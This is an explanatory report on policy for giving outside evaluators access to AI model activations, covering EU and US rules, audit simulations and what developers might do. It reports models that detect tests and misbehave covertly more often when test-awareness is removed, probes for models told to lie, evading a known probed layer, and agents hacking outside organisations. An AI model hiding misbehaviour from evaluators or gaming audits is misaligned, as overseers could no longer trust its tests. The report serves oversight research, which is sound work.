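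Developers sometimes give more access than they have to, as OpenAI did when it showed evaluators its models' written reasoning. But written reasoning exposes much less of a model than its activations would.

### Article 92 of the EU's AI Act

The EU passed the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model if the documents it requested don't show whether the developer is obeying the law. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

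The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's obligations for providers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (European Commission), the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or have a model withdrawn from the market. Hill (2025) reports in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the rules become enforceable in August 2027 for models already on sale in August 2025.

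Article 92 doesn't mention activations or gradients. The European Commission issued detailed rules in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Access may include the weights, the machines that host the model, and the ability "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". That phrase seems to cover both reading activations and steering. Access may also include everything the developer's own employees can use, and the Commission can make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did.

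The regulation leaves the format open. Each time the Commission requests access, it must specify the technical means, tools and components, and it may set a minimum speed. It could therefore ask one company for activations in the format of vLLM-Lens, the UK institute's plugin, and another for something different.

The rules on independence could also exclude experienced evaluators. When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Apollo Research works with all the frontier developers on pre-release tests, so the Commission would have to consider those ties before appointing Apollo's staff.

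The AI Office has started with milder measures. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office prefers informal technical talks and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. No request for model access under Article 92 appears to have become public. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

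Staffing is another limit. McNeil (2026) reported in July, in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code had recommended 100 people for the AI safety unit alone, in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

### Activations in the EU's Code of Practice

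That code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), does mention activations. It is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Most developers of frontier models have signed.

Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, model evaluation teams should get adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" and versions with the fewest safeguards. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The teams should also get enough computing power and time. The Code describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most tests.

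Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to give independent external evaluators adequate access "pursuant to Appendix 3.4", but doesn't repeat that appendix's list of internals. Apollo Research describes Appendix 3.4 as a rule for in-house evaluators. The Future of Life Institute reads the two appendices together and concludes that outsiders should get activations, gradients and logits too. The cross-reference supports the institute's reading, and so does Appendix 3.4's discussion of what to do when a team includes outsiders.

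The words "as appropriate" weaken the promise for both insiders and outsiders. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. That definition is as open to dispute as the "sufficient" access in AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, and the Code has no procedure for settling a disagreement before the model's release.

A developer can also skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. A public call open for 20 business days is an example of an adequate search.

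Some companies wanted even less. An unsigned statement in the Bundestag's public register of lobbying in Germany objected to a draft that called for "non-restrictive" access, saying that such access went far beyond the practice of admitting selected assessors under strict conditions. The final text calls for "adequate" access.

The Code comes closest to a common format in its definition of reproducibility. Developers can use public APIs and technical standards for evaluation, among other methods, to show that others could repeat their tests. The Code also recommends output limits and confidential computing to protect weights, so a secure interface like the one in the GLM-5.1 trial would fit its security rules well.

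### State and federal rules in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), they must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. For each new model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by reporting that.

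An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside checks, the state will be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The advocacy group notes that bills in Illinois and Michigan would require audits.

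SB 53 leaves room for a future interface because it requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a standard for reading activations existed, a developer would have to explain its approach to such standards but could still decline to adopt that one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill would have required developers to hire outside auditors, but the final law does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought the law closer to California's. They also gave the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That power could matter more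 than the current text if the regulator uses it to define outside testing.

The US defence authorisation act for 2026 affects AI companies mainly as suppliers. Section 1533 requires the Defense Department to set up a team to write a common framework for assessing the models it uses. Section 1535 creates a committee to study more advanced AI. Neither section gives independent researchers a right to see activations. Apollo Research still sees military purchasing as a way to raise standards, because the department could make deeper testing a condition of its contracts.

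An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In November, the administration was still refusing to disclose information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether government testers see any model internals.

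| Provision | Internals | Outsiders | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 and the 2026 rules | Weights and "system state" | Experts appointed by the Commission | Set separately in each decision |
| Code of Practice, Appendix 3.4 | Activations, gradients and logits, "as appropriate" | Any evaluation team | None |
| Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Only by reference to 3.4 | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | None |
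| California's SB 53 | None | Developers disclose their role | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | No audit requirement | None |
| Defence act, sections 1533 and 1535 | None | No right of access | None for internals |
| US voluntary framework | Not public | The US government | Not public |

### Apollo's case for equal access

In May 2026 Apollo Research proposed that outside evaluators should get an equivalent of any form of access a developer's own evaluators used. The developer could refuse only by showing that outsiders don't need it or that an alternative would work as well. Under this rule, officials would not have to list every kind of access.

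Apollo's main reason is that models can recognise a test without saying so. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 0.8 percent of cases. Using probes and a tool that translates activations into words, Anthropic found signs of awareness that the reasoning didn't mention in 6.5 percent. With a newer translation method, it found such signs 16 percent of the time. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

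The two higher figures came from different methods, so they don't show that awareness was rising. No one can check them directly either, because a probe may respond to something that only resembles awareness of a test.

There is better evidence that awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. In an experiment with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of the company's o3 model. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. Ordinary customers can't edit a model's reasoning, so an outside evaluator could not have run this experiment without special access.

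Equal access keeps up with technology. If Anthropic's staff start using a new way to read activations, outsiders become entitled to it without a new law. The EU has already adopted a similar principle for its regulator, whose access may match that of a developer's employees, but not for the evaluators developers hire.

The rule could also discourage developers from studying their own models, because a developer that never reads activations would not have to give outsiders access to them. It would not create a common interface either, because each developer could share its own internal tools. A legal minimum for access would address the first problem if officials knew how much access an audit needs.

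### How much access an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this by simulating three kinds of audit. They varied how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make and how large a probe the auditor could train. They ran every combination 64 times.

The fairness audit estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. In the manipulation audit, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the auditor had to notice the substitution. The lie-detection audit used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters that were sometimes instructed to deceive the user.

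| Audit | Models tested | What helped most | Effect of more access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Manipulation | 1,500 small classifiers | Access | Score rose by 0.08 with the model's raw output score, 0.06 with the last hidden layer and 0.05 with the earliest |
| Lies | 4 language models | Access | Score rose by 0.13 with one hidden layer, and by 0.01 or less with each further one |

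The scores for manipulation and lies measure how often the probe ranks a randomly chosen dishonest reply as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

The fairness result makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs more outputs. In the manipulation audit, a probe given only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries. The false answers looked plausible, and only the model's internal values showed that they belonged to a different input.

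Goyal and colleagues gave the auditor access to hidden layers starting from the output and working backwards. In lie detection, nearly all the benefit came from the first layer they provided, which was the model's last layer or close to it. One likely reason is that each layer adds to a running total, so late activations already carry much of what earlier layers computed. Another is that the probe wasn't given the instruction to deceive, but the model's activations depended on it, so the probe may partly have been detecting the instruction rather than the lie.

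More queries did not fully make up for a lack of access to the model's hidden layers. A probe trained on 3,000 replies without that access scored 0.90 on average, while one trained on 100 replies with access to a single hidden layer scored 0.92. A probe trained on 3,000 replies with access to that layer scored 0.98.

The probes were much worse at detecting types of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 on the type of lie used in training to 0.67 on new types. For one type, in which a model gave a different answer under pressure than it usually did, two models' probes scored below 0.5. More access sometimes made the results worse, probably because the probe learned details specific to its training examples. A developer could reasonably cite these results against a rule that treats a probe's result as proof of honesty.

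### A possible minimum

A useful minimum might therefore be small. The lie-detection probe used only 256 numbers per hidden layer for each reply, which Goyal and colleagues produced by averaging the layer's activations over the reply's tokens and compressing the result. At two bytes per number, one layer takes 512 bytes per reply, or about 1.5 megabytes for 3,000 replies. A developer could average and compress the activations itself and send out only the result.

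A rule could require log-probabilities and a summary like this one for several thousand prompts that the evaluator chooses. It should specify the number of prompts as well as the kind of access, because otherwise a developer could provide activations but allow only a few queries. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules set access, data and computing power together for each type of audit.

The evaluator should also choose which layer to read. The manipulation audit benefited from the layer nearest the input, while one of the four language models, Mistral, kept gaining from deeper layers. A developer that knew the layer in advance could train its model to look honest there.

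This minimum would not support every audit, because it would not provide gradients or allow steering, which Apollo wants for tests that a model might recognise as tests. The evidence for it comes from only four language models and mostly concerns one kind of lie. It would be a reasonable starting point for routine tests, as long as evaluators could ask for more access when the risk justified it.

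### What UK open banking shows about imposing an API

Even a precise minimum requirement would not produce a common interface unless the law assigned someone to design one. Banking offers a clear comparison, because Britain and the EU opened bank accounts to outside software at about the same time but treated the format differently.

Budgeting apps in Britain used to ask customers for their bank passwords, log in as them and copy the figures from the screen. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that the large, established banks did not have to compete hard enough. Its *Retail Banking Market Investigation Order 2017* made the nine largest banks set up and pay for a new organisation, under an independent trustee, to write common API standards. The banks had to let customers share account data through those APIs by 13 January 2018.

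Five of the nine banks needed extra time, and the last one did not complete the full programme until 2024. The banks paid for it, and industry estimates put the cost at about £1.5 billion. By July 2025 the organisation, now called Open Banking Limited, counted more than 15 million user connections. Many smaller banks also adopted the standard, although the CMA's order did not cover them. The effect on competition between banks is harder to judge.

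The EU's second Payment Services Directive also made banks open their customers' accounts to other companies, but it did not prescribe one API. Several formats emerged, including one from the Berlin Group, a European industry initiative, and others in France and Poland. An app that worked across Europe had to support many versions or pay an intermediary to translate. Article 92 could easily have the same result, with access secured but no common interface.

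Britain's approach to open banking would be harder to copy for model internals. Banks already agreed on what a balance or a payment was, while two tools can return different numbers for the same activation. Account data belongs to customers, who can consent to sharing it, but activations can reveal a developer's secrets. Open banking also had millions of potential users to justify its cost, and an interface for evaluators might have a few hundred.

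On the other hand, the task might take less work. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code expected its rules for advanced models to cover only about 5 to 15 developers, and open-source tools for reading activations already exist. The Commission could begin without a new law by putting the same technical specification in every request for access under Article 92. Each developer that received a request would have to build to that specification.

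## Which developer would have to move first

The companies behind ONNX, chat completions and the Model Context Protocol did not know whether others would follow. Each company went ahead because it would benefit from the interface even if no one else adopted it.

| | ONNX | Chat completions | Model Context Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mover | Facebook and Microsoft, 2017 | OpenAI, 2023 | Anthropic, 2024 |
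| Market position | Challengers to Google's TensorFlow | Leader | Smaller rival of OpenAI |
| What it gave away | A file format and, later, control of it | Nothing on purpose, but rivals could copy the format from public documentation | The protocol, software libraries and, a year later, the trademarks |
| What it gained | Easier movement of models between its own tools, and support from chip makers | Paying customers and many applications written for its API | More tools that Claude could use |
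| Whose adoption made the convention general | Chip makers and Amazon | Open-source servers, then Google and Anthropic | OpenAI, then Google and Microsoft |

A developer that isn't the market leader can move first, but it needs large developers to adopt its interface. MCP might have remained a convention for Claude users if OpenAI had ignored it.

None of these companies had to reveal how its models worked. They could also correct a bad design by publishing a new version, whereas a developer can't recall leaked weights.

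Closed models also have fewer users who would pay for activations. The forum post *Rogue AI agents* points out that businesses using a closed model have to trust its developer to monitor the activations. Those that object can switch to an open-weight model, so the customers who stay are probably the ones least willing to pay for activations.

### A game with invented numbers

Suppose two developers of closed models must each decide whether to open their models' internals to outside researchers. Using invented numbers, say a developer that stays closed gains 0. One that opens loses 5 to security, staff and the risk of a leak. It gains 2 in public trust if it opens alone and 6 if both open, because researchers can then use the same tools on both models and produce more useful results.

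| | The other stays closed | The other opens |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed | 0 | 0 |
| Open | 2 − 5 = −3 | 6 − 5 = +1 |

Neither developer gains by switching alone, whether both are closed or both are open. If a developer believes the other will open with probability *p*, its average gain from opening is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−3), or 4*p* − 3. This is positive only if *p* is above 75 percent, so a developer could stay closed even if it thought the other would probably open.

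Farrell and Saloner's argument about firms that choose in turn gives some reason for hope. Once one developer has opened, the other gains by following, so the first should expect the other to follow. But the first developer loses while it waits. If the numbers are yearly, it loses 3 in a year alone and needs three years with both open to earn that back.

Customers, an agreement, a law or better technology would each change the numbers.

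| Change | Stay closed | Open alone | Open together | Confidence needed in the other developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −3 | +1 | Above 75% |
| Customers pay each open developer 4 more | 0 | +1 | +5 | None |
| Both make a binding commitment | 0 | Ruled out | +1 | None |
| A penalty of 4 for staying closed | −4 | −3 | +1 | None |
| Safer hardware cuts the cost from 5 to 3 | 0 | −1 | +3 | Above 25% |

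With the penalty, a developer that opens alone still loses 3, but it would lose 4 by staying closed. The penalty also has to be credible. If the regulator punishes only half of the developers that stay closed, the penalty must be above 6 to have the same effect. Safer hardware doesn't make opening alone profitable unless it brings the cost below 2, but it greatly reduces how much developers need to trust each other. Combined with hardware that cuts the cost to 3, a penalty of 2 would be enough.

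The most doubtful number is the 6. If opening brings only 2 regardless of what others do, a joint commitment leaves both developers with −3, and they won't sign it. A developer that wants to be known as the most trustworthy might also gain more from opening alone than from opening alongside others.

### What closed developers have already opened

The closest thing to a joint move so far is a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could leave without public notice. This option made joining much less risky but weakened accountability. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it challenged.

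Developers could use a similar arrangement for activations. Each would sign a promise that took effect only when a second developer signed, so in the game above a developer that signed alone would lose nothing.

Such a promise would have to specify the access precisely, as the events of autumn 2026 showed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with employee-level access and that Sam Altman then pledged the same for OpenAI. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company.

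The terms were narrower than the pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and their written reasoning, which it says is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, later said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

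OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. Still, a company can evidently match a rival's promise publicly and then deliver less. A shared interface would make that harder, because an evaluator could send a standard request and check whether it returned the activations.

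In Goodfire's part of the programme, its researchers will use their own platform to analyse OpenAI's models from the inside, according to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes. A leading closed developer has therefore agreed to let outsiders study its models' internals. But the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

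OpenAI even explored buying Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Altman and other leaders reportedly spoke with the startup several times while staff were trying to understand why OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. The company clearly values the ability to read model internals, but if it had bought Goodfire, outsiders would have lost an independent supplier of that skill.

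Anthropic once tried something closer to an interface, a "Steering API" that let developers strengthen some of the concepts inside Claude to change its answers. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic was offering a test version to interested developers and asking them to share their projects and give feedback in return. Anthropic described the API as research and not ready for commercial use. It covered only a subset of Claude's features, so it revealed much less than raw activations would.

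### Whether early access would last

In mid-2026, members of LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, debated how urgently outsiders should seek access to AI models. The post that started the debate, *Model access for third-parties*, argues that outsiders should push for the same access as developers' employees within 6 to 12 months, because "precedent here might be sticky".

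The post is mainly about using the best models to do research faster. It cites a forecast in which the newest internal model makes software research 2.8 times faster in June 2028, and a model three months older makes it about 2 times faster. By February 2029 the speedups are 84 and 9 times, so the same three-month delay would leave outsiders much further behind. The post's author expects these numbers to overstate the gap because outsiders will often do other kinds of work.

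One reply is that access for studying models is about as important as access for using them, and that people who study models have more need of APIs to the internals. On this view, companies will want to rely less on trusting every employee as models become more capable, so they will build internal APIs that leak fewer secrets even to a malicious employee. Outsiders could then use the same APIs at little extra cost, and if only a fifth as many outsiders as employees had access, the added risk could be small.

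If a developer has already spent 2 of the 5 on protection against its own staff, opening to outsiders costs only 3 more, which has the same effect in the game as safer hardware.

There are signs that companies will need such tools. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards immediate safety work, partly because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so Anthropic has its own reason to improve the software that reads activations. But a monitoring system can warn staff without showing them any activations, so better monitoring won't necessarily produce an API that researchers can use. The reply also acknowledges that companies may restrict their best models to an ever smaller group of employees.

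The evidence that precedents last is weak. One participant in the debate recalled that outsiders could once get the base version of GPT-4, the model before its later training, just by asking OpenAI. Another replied that any non-public model is now harder to get and may require government approval. OpenAI also restricted access to log-probabilities after researchers had begun relying on them.

Precedents also have little effect when nobody knows about them. Some participants thought evaluators might reasonably keep special access quiet so that other groups wouldn't pester the companies for it. Others objected that this meant making the companies' arguments for them.

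Access may last longer when many people have built software on it, as with chat completions. A few evaluators with separate, temporary contracts have much less influence over whether a developer keeps it available.

### Anthropic

Anthropic looks like the closed developer most likely to move first. It has already given away one interface successfully, and it uses its models' internals in its own safety tests. For example, Apollo Research notes that in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to awareness of being tested and found that some kinds of misbehaviour increased. An outside evaluator with access to the same controls could repeat the test.

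Anthropic also has a tool that might let outsiders learn about internals without receiving the raw numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the text must carry information about the activation. The trained systems captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

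The tool helped researchers find an error in training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The texts suggested that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers.

Anthropic could offer auditors these texts instead of activations. It would have to keep the second part of the system private, because anyone who had it could rebuild much of each activation. Auditors would also need a way to check the texts, which sometimes contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code, along with finished systems for popular open models, so outsiders can at least learn how reliable the method is.

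Anthropic has also opened other data without waiting for its rivals. Its *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude. They chose their own questions and worked through an Anthropic tool that protected users' privacy. Shevlane had proposed a similar arrangement for model internals.

The main evidence against Anthropic is its treatment of the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic had written in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that deeper access made government testing more effective, but it did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 to test before the model's launch on 1 September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out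 of such tests, and that similar American organisations did get access. Miles Brundage, a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, called the decision a "worrying precedent", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. If Anthropic withholds even early access to a model, it may not be ready to open the model's internals.

Anthropic's release of MCP is also an imperfect guide to whether it would open Claude's internals. Opening them would put secrets at risk, and Anthropic would gain mostly trust and perhaps some free research.

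### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

If OpenAI added activations to its API, other companies would probably copy the format quickly, because thousands of programs already send requests in OpenAI's formats. OpenAI could also learn what outside researchers need through its arrangement with Goodfire.

But OpenAI has little need to go first. Its API became common without any such field, and it has recently narrowed access, both to log-probabilities and in the embedded programme. It seems better placed to spread an interface that someone else has started, as it did with MCP.

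Google DeepMind has the most practical experience of secure testing, because it has run a commercial Gemini model in its double-blind pilot. It has also let outside testers turn safety filters down or off, according to an older forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, which contrasts this with the apparently shallow access Anthropic gave the UK institute. But changing a filter is very different from reading activations, which the pilot apparently did not allow.

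Google's software would make an early move harder, because an interface to internals would have to work with many more of the proprietary functions that complicated the pilot. Google also followed others in adopting chat completions and MCP, and its own protocol, A2A, did not expose Gemini's internals. DeepMind might be well suited to build the secure system, but it would probably want others to commit at the same time.

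### Open-weight developers and government institutes

Developers of open-weight models can move first with almost no risk of exposing their secrets. Some already publish much more than weights, such as Ai2, a research institute that also releases its training tools and data. In September 2026, Ai2 reported that Goodfire had used these to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples, which would not have been possible with activations alone.

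Companies that host these models could agree on a format and give developers of monitoring software a reason to use it. The commercial record is discouraging, though. Goodfire stopped supporting its Ember API. Use of Ember had tripled every month after launch, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, but it could still have been small if it started from very little. A format for open models also wouldn't force closed developers to adopt it. It would mainly help by settling the technical details in advance, so that a closed developer could open its model without designing an interface from scratch.

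Government institutes could be the first large users. The UK AI Security Institute built vLLM-Lens, and its *Why we're working on white box control* describes a dedicated team that observes and modifies activations. Because the institute tests models from several developers, it could ask each of them for the same format, which would then be used regularly from the start.

However, an institute that relies on voluntary access can't force a developer to grant it. After Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without British testing, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that such an institute "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent tests compulsory. The Next Web notes that the institute still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra around that time, so Anthropic's decision did not end cooperation with American companies.

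Even a willing developer may not be free to choose its partners. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, organisations now need the Trump administration's approval to receive restricted models through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, two programmes for cybersecurity work. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources dispute that. If this practice extended to research access, Anthropic might need the US government's permission to show Claude's activations to testers in London.
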